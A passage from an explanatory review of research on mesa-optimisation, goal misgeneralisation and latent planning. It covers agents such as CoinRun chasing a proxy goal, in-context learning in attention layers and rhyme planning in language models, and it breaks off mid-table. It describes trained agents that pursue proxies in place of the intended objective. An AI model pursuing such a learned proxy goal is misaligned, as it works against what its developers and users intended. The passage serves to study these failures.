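The network's memory also matters. In another experiment, the network saw two unfamiliar images and had to turn towards one of them. One image was worth 1 point and the other minus 1, and their positions changed from trial to trial. A successful network chose correctly from the second trial onwards, whichever image it had tried first, even with images it had never seen in training. To do this, it had to remember an image and its value over many steps of movement. With the best settings, 43 per cent of training runs reached the highest possible performance when the network had two stacked memory layers, compared with 26 per cent when it had one.

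Two further experiments look more like planning. In the first, the network had five pulls on 11 levers. One of the first ten levers gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1. The eleventh gave between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identified the lever that gave 5. Pulling the eleventh lever first yields only 0.55 on average, but it leaves four pulls for the best lever, for an average total of 20.55. Trying the other ten in turn yields about 11. The trained network pulled the eleventh lever once and then used what it had learned. Thompson sampling never benefited from this information.

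The network gave up immediate reward for information, but it didn't necessarily weigh one against the other. The informative lever was the same in every episode, so a fixed rule of pulling lever 11 and then the lever it pointed to would have been enough. The comparison between short-term loss and long-term gain could have taken place entirely during training.

The second experiment used a task that neuroscientists use to distinguish planning from habit. One action usually led to state X and the other to state Y, each with a probability of 0.75. In each episode, one state gave a reward 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. Suppose a player takes the action that usually leads to Y, but it leads to X and is rewarded. A player who repeats rewarded actions will choose the same action again, while one who uses a model of the task will switch to the action that usually leads to X. The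 network switched, even though it had been trained with a model-free method.

Wang and colleagues warn that this pattern has other possible interpretations. Since the transition probabilities were the same in every episode, a network could produce it without any look-ahead by following the rule "after a reward in X, choose the first action". Changing the transition probabilities between episodes would be a stronger test, because the network would have to learn them before it could use them.

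### How one attention layer can take a learning step

Transformers can also learn within an input. In the 2023 sequence-prediction study by von Oswald and colleagues, a hidden matrix turns each observation $s_t$ into the next, and the inner objective is the squared error of a guessed matrix $\Phi$. If $\Phi$ starts at zero, one step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ gives

$$\Phi = \eta \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} s_{t'+1}\, s_{t'}^{\top}$$

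and the prediction for the next observation is

$$\Phi s_t = \eta \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} s_{t'+1}\,\bigl(s_{t'}^{\top} s_t\bigr).$$

An attention layer can compute the second formula. Each position in the sequence supplies a key and a value, and the current position supplies a query. In linear attention, a simplified version, the layer multiplies each value by the match between its key and the query, then adds up the results. If the keys are past observations, the values are the observations that followed them, and the query is the current observation, this sum equals the prediction after one gradient step. The layer's parameters set $\eta$, and the layer can compute the prediction without representing the matrix $\Phi$ explicitly.

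A single step finds the right rule only if the step size suits the scale of the data. Suppose the hidden rule flips a number's sign, and the sequence so far is 2, −2, 2. The two completed pairs contribute −4 each, so the sum is −8. With $\eta = 1/8$, the layer computes $\Phi = -1$ and correctly predicts −2. But if the sequence is 1, −1, 1, the sum is only −2, and the same step size gives $\Phi = -1/4$ and a prediction of −0.25 instead of −1.

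### Evidence from trained transformers

This construction shows what a transformer could do. To see what training produces, von Oswald and colleagues used a new random matrix for every sequence, so a network could not succeed by memorising one. After training, the parameters of a single layer of linear attention had almost exactly the predicted pattern, and its error matched that of one gradient step. In a six-layer version, they could replace the 3,200 parameters in each attention unit with 16 and lose almost no accuracy.

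According to the theory, deeper networks also rescale the data from layer to layer as they repeat the step, which lets each step move more directly towards the best fit. Probes supported this, since both the rescaled data and the correct next observation became easier to read from the network's activity in later layers and with longer inputs.

The results also held for standard transformers, including on sequences that followed non-linear rules and sequences the network could only partly observe. As the input grew, the errors of three- and seven-layer networks fell almost exactly as the theoretical procedure's errors did with three and seven steps. The researchers had tuned the procedure to predict well, not to imitate the networks, which makes the match more convincing.

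A rival explanation was that the network finds the most similar past observation and copies whatever came after it. But copying gets much worse as observations gain dimensions, whereas fitting a matrix hardly does. Copying also needs strongly non-linear attention, yet when von Oswald and colleagues replaced individual attention layers with linear ones, performance on high-dimensional data barely changed, except when they replaced the first layer, which joins neighbouring observations together. The case for an inner regression is therefore strong in these tasks, though it is less direct for full transformers than for the single layer, where the procedure is visible in the parameters.

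The networks also kept optimising the inner objective from training on data where it was partly wrong. The researchers gave the trained networks a list of unrelated questions and answers, each answer computed from its question by the same hidden matrix. The networks' predictions improved as the list grew, although they had never trained on this task. But the predictions got worse for a while first, because the networks treated every neighbouring pair as an example of the rule, including each answer and the unrelated question after it. A specially trained marker between the examples reduced the problem. The agent that follows a red object past the door makes a similar mistake, but here only the accuracy of a prediction is at stake.

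### When training finds this procedure

Experiments cannot establish how generally gradient descent arrives at such a solution. Zheng, Huang and colleagues proved a result for the simplest case, a single layer of linear attention, in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024). In their sequences, the hidden matrix multiplies each coordinate by a number of magnitude 1, so the observations never grow or shrink. They also assumed that the layer's parameters start in a simple diagonal pattern and that training takes infinitely small steps.

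Under these assumptions, the outcome of training depends on how the sequences begin. If the coordinates of the first observation are drawn independently from one distribution with zero mean and finite moments, training converges to a layer that carries out one gradient step on the squared error, starting from $\Phi = 0$.

Even so, the resulting optimiser can be a poor one. If the first observation comes from a normal distribution, the network's prediction averages only one-fifth of the correct value, however long the input is. The reason is the problem of scale in the sign-flipping example. When the training sequences are long, training settles on a step size of

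$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[x^4]}{\mathbb{E}[x^6]} = \frac{3\sigma^4}{15\sigma^6} = \frac{1}{5\sigma^2},$$

where $x$ is one coordinate of the first observation and $\sigma^2$ is its variance. The prediction equals the correct value multiplied by this step size and by $x^2$, and since $x^2$ averages $\sigma^2$, the result is one-fifth. Sequences with large numbers dominate the squared error, so the step size suits them and is too small for the rest. The layer succeeds if every sequence begins with a single non-zero coordinate of the same size, because one step size is then right for all of them.

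Zheng and colleagues proved that the result fails if every sequence starts with a 1 in every coordinate. The trained layer then doesn't carry out plain gradient descent unless researchers hold some of its parameters fixed. In simulations, it learned something close to gradient descent on rescaled data. Ordinary random starting parameters gave the same prediction errors in simulations as the diagonal start, which suggests that the diagonal assumption isn't crucial. But the proof doesn't cover standard attention or networks with several layers, and Zheng and colleagues expect more complex models to overcome the one-fifth failure. Within its narrow setting, the work separates the question of whether training produces an inner optimiser from the question of whether that optimiser is any good at the task.

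### Layers with an optimiser built in

Engineers have since built this kind of learning into layers deliberately, mainly to make long inputs cheaper to process. Standard attention has to keep every earlier position available. The alternatives store a matrix $S$ of fixed size, which maps keys to values, and update it as each new word arrives. A design called DeltaNet uses the rule

$$S_t = S_{t-1} - \beta_t\,(S_{t-1}k_t - v_t)\,k_t^{\top}.$$

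The layer looks up its memory's prediction for the new key $k_t$, compares it with the actual value $v_t$, and corrects part of the error. This update is one gradient step on the latest example, with step size $\beta_t$. *One Token, Many Lessons* (2026) places several newer designs in the same family. Gated DeltaNet also lets old associations fade, Kimi Delta Attention lets different parts of the memory fade at different rates, and Gated DeltaNet-2 controls erasing and writing separately.

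For each word, MesaNet, the 2025 design by von Oswald and colleagues, fits all the examples so far by running up to 30 rounds of a standard equation-solving method. Stopping when the answer is accurate enough cuts the average to about nine rounds without making predictions worse. Some parts of the network need more rounds as the input gets longer, so test-time compute varies with the input, and the extra work doesn't appear in text. A billion-parameter MesaNet predicted text about as well as a comparable transformer on average, but it was worse at recalling facts from its input, scoring 41.8 per cent against the transformer's 52.3 per cent.

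In *Preconditioned DeltaNet*, Tumma, Loo and Rus (2026) look for a compromise that needs less computation. They prove that linear attention and DeltaNet would both give the exact regression solution if they fully accounted for how the keys overlap. Their own layers approximate this correction, and improved recall and language modelling in models with 340 million and 1 billion parameters. They also report that MesaNet's solver is prone to numerical instability in training, although its designers describe it as stable.

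*Depth Memory* (2026) describes a network that performs the regression across its layers. Each layer supplies an example and passes an updated solution to the next. *DeltaNet-PC* (2026) describes a memory based on exact regression that can be trained without storing activity from the whole sequence.

In these designs, people choose the optimisation method, but ordinary training determines part of what it optimises, because training shapes the keys and values each layer produces and so the regression problem the layer solves. Von Oswald and colleagues make this point about MesaNet, and connect it with mesa-optimisation because the inner objectives come from the base optimiser. They found that these objectives differed widely across the network. Researchers can therefore know exactly how a model's internal optimiser works without knowing what it optimises.

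### Objectives about the world

The table compares these cases by what the inner process improves and how it affects the environment.

| Network | Source of the inner procedure | What it improves | Selects actions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer predicting sequences | Training | Fit to observations already received | No |
| DeltaNet and MesaNet | Engineers, with learned keys and values | Fit to keys and values already received | No |
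| Recurrent agent on bandits | Training | Reward over the rest of the episode | Yes |

An inner regression optimises its fit to data, but it is not an agent. Making it more powerful, as MesaNet does, only improves the fit. The regression could be part of an agent if another part of the network used its predictions to choose actions, but the regression alone would not supply the agent's goal.

The recurrent agents come closer to being agentic mesa-optimisers. They choose actions that affect what they learn, and they accept short-term losses that lead to more reward later. Because they keep learning after their parameters are frozen, their behaviour also depends on what they experience during deployment, which earlier testing may not cover.

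However, the evidence that these networks optimise anything internally is weaker than for the transformers, because it comes from behaviour. A network could play bandits well by keeping a running score for each lever and applying a formula that balances high scores against uncertainty. It would have to compare the scores, but not predict the results of different sequences of pulls. In Demski's terms, that might be closer to mesa-control than to mesa-search.

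The inner learner's objective is also unclear. The network receives the reward as a number in its input, and training strengthens whatever use of that number leads to high total reward. The network might use the number as a quantity to maximise, or as evidence about which lever or image to choose. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the number in the input was always the reward that the base optimiser used, so both would produce the same behaviour.

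## Which goal a trained agent pursues

The bandit experiments could not show whether a network treats reward as something to maximise or only as evidence about the levers. A network's goal can remain unclear even when the network clearly plans. Editing a Sokoban agent's plan changes its route but doesn't show what a plan must achieve for the agent to choose it.

### The button and the lamp

Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that can press a button. Each press turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else can turn it on. The base objective depends only on whether the lamp is on. A mesa-optimiser whose goal was to have the lamp on would press the button as often as it could, and so would one whose goal was to press the button. Both would get the same reward, so training would not favour either. This problem is called *unidentifiability*.

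In this example, the training data do contain the answer. The reward arrives when the lamp comes on, not when the agent presses the button, so a person reading the record could work out which of them mattered. But the base optimiser only selects for behaviour. If $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $\pi_\theta$ for the resulting policy, then

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}\bigl(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\bigr), \qquad \text{where} \quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\bigl(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\bigr).$$

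The mesa-objective $O_{\text{mesa}}$ affects the training score only through the policy it produces. To distinguish the two goals, engineers would need situations where the goals lead to different actions, such as a room with a second switch for the lamp. In the maze with red doors, even a person reading the record could not tell which goal was intended.

### Why training may favour proxies

If many objectives fit the training data, Hubinger and colleagues argue that an agent is more likely to learn a *proxy* than the intended objective, though it might still learn the intended one by luck. A proxy is an objective that correlates with the base objective during training but may diverge from it later.

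A trained agent may pursue proxies for the base objective partly because they save computation at run time. An agent that aimed directly at the base objective would have to work out which things lead to it. Training can do this work in advance by giving the agent useful proxies. For example, a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to realise that stubbing a toe slightly reduces its chance of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain can skip this reasoning. Even an imperfect proxy can improve performance if it leaves more computation for planning. The saving should be larger in complex environments, which also offer more proxies.

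Proxies can also be simpler to represent. Far more objectives match the base objective in training than match it everywhere, so some that match only in training are probably simpler than any that always match. This is especially likely if the agent can't observe what the base objective measures. Early humans could easily detect food and pain, but they could not have learned about DNA from their senses, so to care about their genes they would have needed an inborn model of DNA.

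The third reason is that some abilities develop before others. A new component may bring no benefit until the components it depends on are working, as with the parts of a search routine. A cleaning robot whose goal is to sweep dusty floors as often as possible has to predict how its movements lead to sweeping, but one whose goal is clean floors must also know how sweeping affects cleanliness. The sweeping goal depends on fewer components, so it may develop first. A robot with that goal will scatter dust and sweep it up again if it later discovers that it can.

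Penalising running time may make mesa-optimisers rarer, but it could make proxy goals more common among those that still arise, because ready-made proxies also save time. Larger networks can represent the base objective more accurately, but they may also be more likely to contain a mesa-optimiser. All of these arguments are informal, and they assume that the network has a distinct objective, which nobody has clearly identified in the Sokoban agent.

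### Coins, keys and chests

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested whether agents trained by reward pick up proxy goals. They modified games from Procgen, a collection of games with automatically generated levels, and trained feedforward networks on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. With so many levels, an agent could not do well by memorising a few routes.

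In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only thing that earns any. The coin was always at the right-hand end during training, but in the test levels it could be anywhere the agent could reach. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them. A simple program that kept moving right and sometimes jumped got it in 55.50 per cent, because the coin is often in the agent's path. The trained agent's small lead could come entirely from avoiding monsters and not getting stuck, so its score doesn't show that it was pursuing the coin. In one level it jumped endlessly against the right-hand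 wall, although the coin was visible behind it.

Armstrong and colleagues also tested a direct remedy for unidentifiability. Their algorithm used unrewarded test levels to propose two possible goals, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end. After a person chose the coin, further training raised the success rate to 71.70 per cent. The algorithm is proprietary, so this result is hard to check.

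The keys and chests game tests a different kind of proxy. The agent walks through a maze collecting keys, each of which opens one chest, and only opening chests earns reward. Langosco and colleagues trained it in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When they tested it with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. The average reward was much lower than in training. The agent may have learned to pursue keys because it found them more often than it opened chests, so they gave it more frequent signs of progress.

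A further experiment compared two parts of the CoinRun network. The actor chooses actions, while the critic predicts future reward and helps determine which actions training strengthens. Across 950 images, the critic's predictions were much higher at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no significant difference. The researchers then let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's prediction was highest just before the wall, but in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it walked through and kept going right. The actor and the critic had learned different proxies, so inferring the agent's goal from the critic would have given the wrong answer.

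### How much variety is enough

The CoinRun levels had many different layouts, but this did not help because the coin was always in the same place. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, agents were much more likely to go for it, and higher percentages made this more likely still. Shah, Varma and colleagues replicated the original failure in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that if the coin could be anywhere in the last 20 per cent of each training level, the agent learned to find it anywhere in a level.

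Other tasks need more variety in their training levels. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three new maze games and varied the share of training levels in which the intended goal and the proxy required different behaviour. The table shows roughly how large that share had to be before ordinary training produced the intended goal.

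| Task | Proxy goal | Share of levels needed |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Reach the right-hand end | 2%, the smallest share tested |
| Cheese in a corner | Reach the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys | 10% |

Ordinary training maximises average reward, so levels where the goals differ have little effect if they are rare. If an agent can earn at most 1 point per level and the goals differ in only 1 per cent of levels, failing all of those levels lowers its average by at most 0.01 points. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that such an agent can count as nearly optimal if this loss is within training's margin of error.

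They therefore tested methods based on *regret*, the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent gets. An agent that follows a proxy has high regret in exactly the levels where the proxy fails. A second program can search for high-regret levels and include them in training more often, so the agent no longer benefits from ignoring them. In the corner task, every regret-based method produced the intended goal when only 1 per cent of the original levels distinguished the two goals. The strongest method also made edited copies of high-regret levels and used the best possible score for each. It worked well in all three games at every non-zero share of distinguishing levels, down to 0.001 per cent.

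Real tasks rarely have a known best score. When the program had to estimate that score from the agent's past results, the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training in keys and chests. All of these methods also require engineers to create unusual situations and reward the agent correctly in them, so they can't fix a proxy that differs from the intended goal only in situations the engineers can't simulate.

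### An agent with two destinations

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internal workings of one of the agents from the original experiments. The agent had 3.5 million parameters and had trained in mazes where the cheese was always within the 5 by 5 squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

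In about 5,000 mazes where the two destinations required different routes, the agent reached the cheese 71.4 per cent of the time. Mini and colleagues could predict its destination with 82.4 per cent accuracy from three distances, such as the distance from the fork to the cheese. They conclude that the agent has several goals and that the situation determines which one it follows.

The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a grid of 16 by 16 numbers. Eleven of them seemed to mark the position of the cheese. To check this, the researchers replaced the activity in those channels with activity from another maze. The agent's preferred move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly by marking where the cheese is,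 although they also carry some other information.

The researchers then set one number out of 32,768, at a single position in one channel, to a high value. The agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. In smaller mazes, the average probability of each correct step towards the chosen square was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese's location.

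These interventions clearly control the agent's destination, but they may work by changing where the network detects cheese, without changing the agent's goal. Mini and colleagues also subtracted the difference between the network's activity with cheese and without it, which made the agent much less likely to seek the cheese. But this was often equivalent to hiding the cheese from the network, and adding the same difference did not make the agent seek it more. Adding a similar difference for the top-right corner attracted the agent to that corner, but subtracting it did not drive the agent away. They had found ways to redirect the agent, but had not found a stored preference that they could strengthen or weaken.

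### Preferences between unfamiliar objects

An agent might behave erratically when training hasn't determined what it should do. Brown and Young (2026) tested this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* with 108 agents in small mazes. They trained 12 agents to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, then trained copies of these agents on second goals to produce the other 96. They gave every agent a choice between two objects, using 276 pairs and running 100 episodes for each pair. Some objects had colours or shapes that no agent had seen in training.

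The choices were surprisingly consistent. For each agent, the researchers gave every object a score based on three-quarters of the pairs. In 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often. Training had not required the agents to rank objects like this.

Shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in a related test. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it picked the gem 89 per cent of the time. Both studies used similar image-processing networks, so the broad type of network isn't enough to predict which feature becomes the proxy.

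Earlier training also affected agents' later preferences. If an agent's first goal was a red cross, it remained attracted to red things and crosses after training on a second goal, even one that was neither red nor a cross. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned less about the second goal's other feature. This suggests another way for proxies to survive, because training does little to develop a new preference when an existing one already earns reward. Brown and Young fitted a simple mathematical model only to agents with one goal, and it predicted the choices of agents with two. But a version that ignored the order of training did almost as well, so order probably accounts for only a small part of the differences. They also ran each agent's training only once.

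### Goals or habits

None of these experiments shows that an agent searches for ways to reach a goal. Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation. CoinRun is the easiest case to explain without search, because "move right and avoid obstacles" describes nearly everything the agent did, including walking through the wall. A habit of approaching any visible key could explain much of the behaviour in keys and chests. The consistent rankings found by Brown and Young might likewise reflect only a fixed strength of attraction to each colour and shape.

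The maze agent is harder to explain this way, because one change to its internal activity can send it along a different route, so it must have some flexible way of turning a location into movements. But Mini and colleagues found that straight-line distance to the cheese affected its choice even after they accounted for the number of steps to get there. Straight-line distance should not affect an agent that compared routes by length. The result looks more like an attraction to nearby cheese, though they did not test whether the network compares routes before moving.

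The objection is therefore right that these failures are weak evidence for mesa-optimisers. They can still be harmful, since an agent with good habits can go competently to the wrong place. Whether an agent plans or acts from habit matters more as agents improve. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo et al., 2022) points out that if a planner has learned the wrong goal, better predictions can make it pursue that goal more effectively. An agent that never uses predictions to choose its actions would not get worse in this way. The paper also defines internally represented goals broadly enough to include learned representations that play the role of a goal in model-free agents. The cheese channels might qualify, even if the network does no search.

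### Measuring goal-directedness from behaviour

Any system's behaviour fits some goal, so a useful measure of goal-directedness has to compare that goal with a simpler explanation of the behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues use the term *behavioural objective* for the goal an observer would infer from a system's actions. Even a bottle cap has one, which is to behave exactly like a bottle cap.

Langosco and colleagues make this comparison with a method that Laurent Orseau and others proposed in 2018. Let $\tau$ be the path an agent takes. One explanation is that it was pursuing some goal $R$, and the other is that it was a "device" following some fixed rule $d$. The method adds up how well all the candidates of each kind predict the path:

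$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

Here $\eta$ is the weight given to each goal or rule in advance. Behaviour counts as goal misgeneralisation if the reward is low but $p_{\text{agt}}$ is higher than $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average. They tried this on a 20-by-20 grid, using paths they generated to imitate four types of behaviour. Lower numbers in the middle columns mean a better explanation.

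| Behaviour | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old place after the goal moves | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders when it starts somewhere new | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method correctly separates an agent with the wrong goal from one that is lost, but its answer depends on which rules it considers. In this test, a rule could respond only to the type of square directly ahead, such as a wall or an empty space. The method would therefore classify a table that stored a direction for every square as an agent if it led to the old goal, even if the table didn't represent any goal. Langosco and colleagues add that sensible weights for possible goals are hard to choose, and that the calculation quickly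 becomes impractical in larger environments.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes another measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness. It draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that a system has a goal to the extent that assuming one helps predict what it does. Researchers can use the measure whether or not they know the goal in advance. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) calls for more research into measuring goal-directedness in leading models, which could lead to safety tests for goal-directedness. It describes its own work as preliminary and says reliable tests need substantial further research.

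A purely behavioural measure gives the same score to any two systems that behave identically in every test. It can't distinguish an agent whose goal is light from one whose goal is to press the lamp's button until someone changes how the lamp works. It also can't distinguish a planner from a sufficiently large table of stored moves. Internal evidence can help in both cases if researchers check it against behaviour. This check mattered in CoinRun, where the critic was the obvious place to look for the agent's goal. The critic suggested that the goal was a wall, but the agent walked straight through it.

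## What scaling does to planning and to consistent goal pursuit

The CoinRun agents were consistent, heading for the right-hand end of nearly every level, but nobody has shown that they planned. An agent could also plan skilfully on every attempt but aim at something different each time. People who worry about powerful mesa-optimisers usually assume that AI systems will gain both planning ability and a steady objective as they grow. Researchers have mostly measured the two separately, and finding one in a system is not evidence that it has the other.

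"Scale" also covers several quantities that can change independently. The table pairs each of them with an earlier result.

| Quantity | Earlier result |
|---|---|
| Parameters | On harder Sokoban levels, the DRC beat a ResNet more than twice its size |
| Training | Most of the DRC's benefit from waiting appeared in the first 4 per cent of training |
| Task diversity | Transformers learned to search graphs from a balanced training set, but did badly after training on random graphs |
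| Episode length | Agents provably need a world model only if their goals extend over several steps |
| Test-time compute | Sokoban agents solved more levels when they had time to wait |

Most scaling studies of language models vary only the number of parameters by comparing models of different sizes from one family. Even this comparison can be confounded, because a developer may train the small and large models differently.

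### Choosing a rhyme in advance

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found that Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes plans ahead when writing the second line of a rhyming couplet. Although it produces text one word at a time, it can choose the line's last word first and write towards it, rather than improvising and looking for a rhyme at the end.

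The researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They separated its activity into simpler features, much as Lin and colleagues did with a chess network. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers then suppressed both features and added one for "green". Only when they did this at the line break did it affect the last word of the second line.

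The planned word also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features activated other features that respond to comparisons, which helped produce "like". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a transition that suited "habit" instead. They added features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70 per cent of cases.

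This comes fairly close to internal planning, because the model had two candidate endings and built a line around one of them. The experiments don't show how it chose between them. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. For the rest, they could not tell whether their method had missed the features or the model had improvised. They studied a single model, whose size Anthropic has not published, so their results can't show whether planning grows with scale.

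### One word ahead

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for the same ability in Qwen-3, a family of openly available models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They examined five sizes, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, and set two conditions for planning:

- **Forward planning:** an internal representation of a future word causes the model to write that word later.
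- **Backward planning:** the same representation causes the model to write something beforehand that makes the word fit.

These conditions exclude many results from probes. If a model always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could probably predict its output several steps ahead, but this counting needs no plan. The backward condition is even stricter. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the next word is "is", which the model could predict without knowing the capital.

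In the main test, models had to continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", but a model should write "an" rather than the more common "a" only if it already represents the word that comes next. All five models usually wrote "a" when it was correct. The two smallest always wrote "a", even when the answer needed "an". The models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters did better, but only the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it.

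Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the smaller models simply could not work out the right word. They used sums such as five dogs of which four leave, where the answer determines whether to write "is" or "are". Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out the number but still wrote things like "there are 1 dog", because they did not use the number in time to choose the verb.

Interventions confirmed that features for the planned word influenced the choice of article. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active before the article and fed into features that favoured "an". When the researchers set such features to zero, models became less likely to write "an" in cases they had previously got right. Multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely in cases the models had got wrong, while multiplying random features didn't help. Neither change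 had much effect when the correct article was "a", which models tend to write anyway.

The same interventions worked in the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models. Far fewer planning features were active when these models failed than when they succeeded, so they seem to have the mechanism but not to use it reliably.

A simpler explanation is that the "accountant" feature directly promotes "an". To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features while holding all the others fixed. The effects became much weaker, and boosting the features now hurt as often as it helped. The planned word therefore seems to work partly through other features that represent the choice of article. The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single unit, but this is much less plausible for a phrase like "is 1 dog left".

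The 14-billion-parameter model therefore meets both conditions, but it plans only one word and adjusts the word before it. The task doesn't require it to compare several continuations, so the result is weaker evidence of search than the competing routes in the Sokoban agent.

### Little planning across a whole line

Writing a rhyming couplet requires planning further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen gave their models 985 first lines written by a larger Qwen-3 model and had each model write the second line. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a full rhyme about 60 per cent of the time and at least matched the vowel about 80 per cent.

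The larger models mostly rhymed without planning the second line, and began it with little preparation for its ending. Near the end of the line, features that detect this position directed the model's attention back to the end of the first line, which supplied the sound to match.

To test for backward planning, the researchers suppressed the original rhyme sound at the end of the first line and added a different one. The larger models then ended the second line with the new rhyme in about 40 per cent of cases, and also changed words in the middle of the line. The researchers removed the last word from these altered lines and checked whether they led to the new rhyme more easily than the original lines did. With the new sound still added, the models were about equally likely to produce the new rhyme from either line, so the changes in wording had not made it easier to reach.

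Some models showed signs of planning over shorter distances. In a few couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model had an active feature for a particular word, such as "night", before it wrote "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen boosted such features while models continued simple stories, the larger models more often wrote a whole phrase leading up to the word, such as "had a recurring dream". But the result depended on how strongly they boosted the feature, and few outputs were coherent, contained the word and prepared for it.

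They conclude that models learn to plan piece by piece, starting with common cases that have a large effect on their training score. They also suggest that training by prediction reduces the pressure to plan, for a reason that also affected the path-finding networks. If a model wrongly predicts "a", training still supplies the correct "an" before the model has to predict the next word. A model trained by reward on its own writing would have to continue from its mistake. If this hypothesis is right, changing how a model is trained could make it plan more without making it larger.

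### Information that a model holds but does not use

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested 14 models on couplets. The models came from three families: Qwen3, Google's Gemma-3 and Meta's Llama-3. The largest had 70 billion parameters.

The first experiment used probes to predict the second line's rhyming word from activity at the line break. Their advantage over probes on the first word of the second line grew with model size. The largest gap in accuracy rose from 0.11 in the smallest Gemma-3 model to 0.38 in the largest. In the other families, the gap was indistinguishable from zero in models with up to 8 billion parameters but clear in the largest models. On ordinary text, probes looking eight words ahead did no better than guesses based on word frequency, so models don't store this much information about future words in all text.

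Ma and Rui then tested whether models use the information. In one example, the model read a first line ending in "fright" while they replaced its activity at one position with activity from a line ending in "fear". They counted how often the second line rhymed with the replacement word. The table shows some of the results from replacing the activity in every layer.

| Model | Rhyme changed by replacing the first line's last word | Rhyme changed by replacing the line break |
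|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |

Only the largest Gemma-3 model relied on the line break. About halfway through its 62 layers, five attention heads copy the rhyme information from the last word to the line break, and the model uses this copy from then on. Other models that can rhyme keep taking the information from the last word. The information that probes find at their line breaks may be there only because that position attends to the word before it.

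A Llama-3 model with 70 billion parameters lacks a mechanism that a Gemma-3 model with 27 billion has, so parameter count alone doesn't explain the difference. Ma and Rui do not know whether architecture or training explains it, and they used only five pairs of prompts for these interventions. Their test is also less demanding than the backward condition. It shows that one model carries a rhyme sound through the line break, which the model could do without choosing a word in advance or writing towards it. So even if probes can decode more about later text in larger models, that is only weak evidence that larger models plan more.

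### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied consistency. If a model pursues the wrong goal, one would expect it to fail in much the same way each time. If it is merely unreliable, its failures should vary. To measure the difference, they gave models the same task many times. Bias is the distance between the average answer and the correct one, and variance is how widely the answers scatter around their own average:

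$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Suppose the correct answer is 10, and four invented models each answer four times.

| Model | Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13, 13, 13, 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
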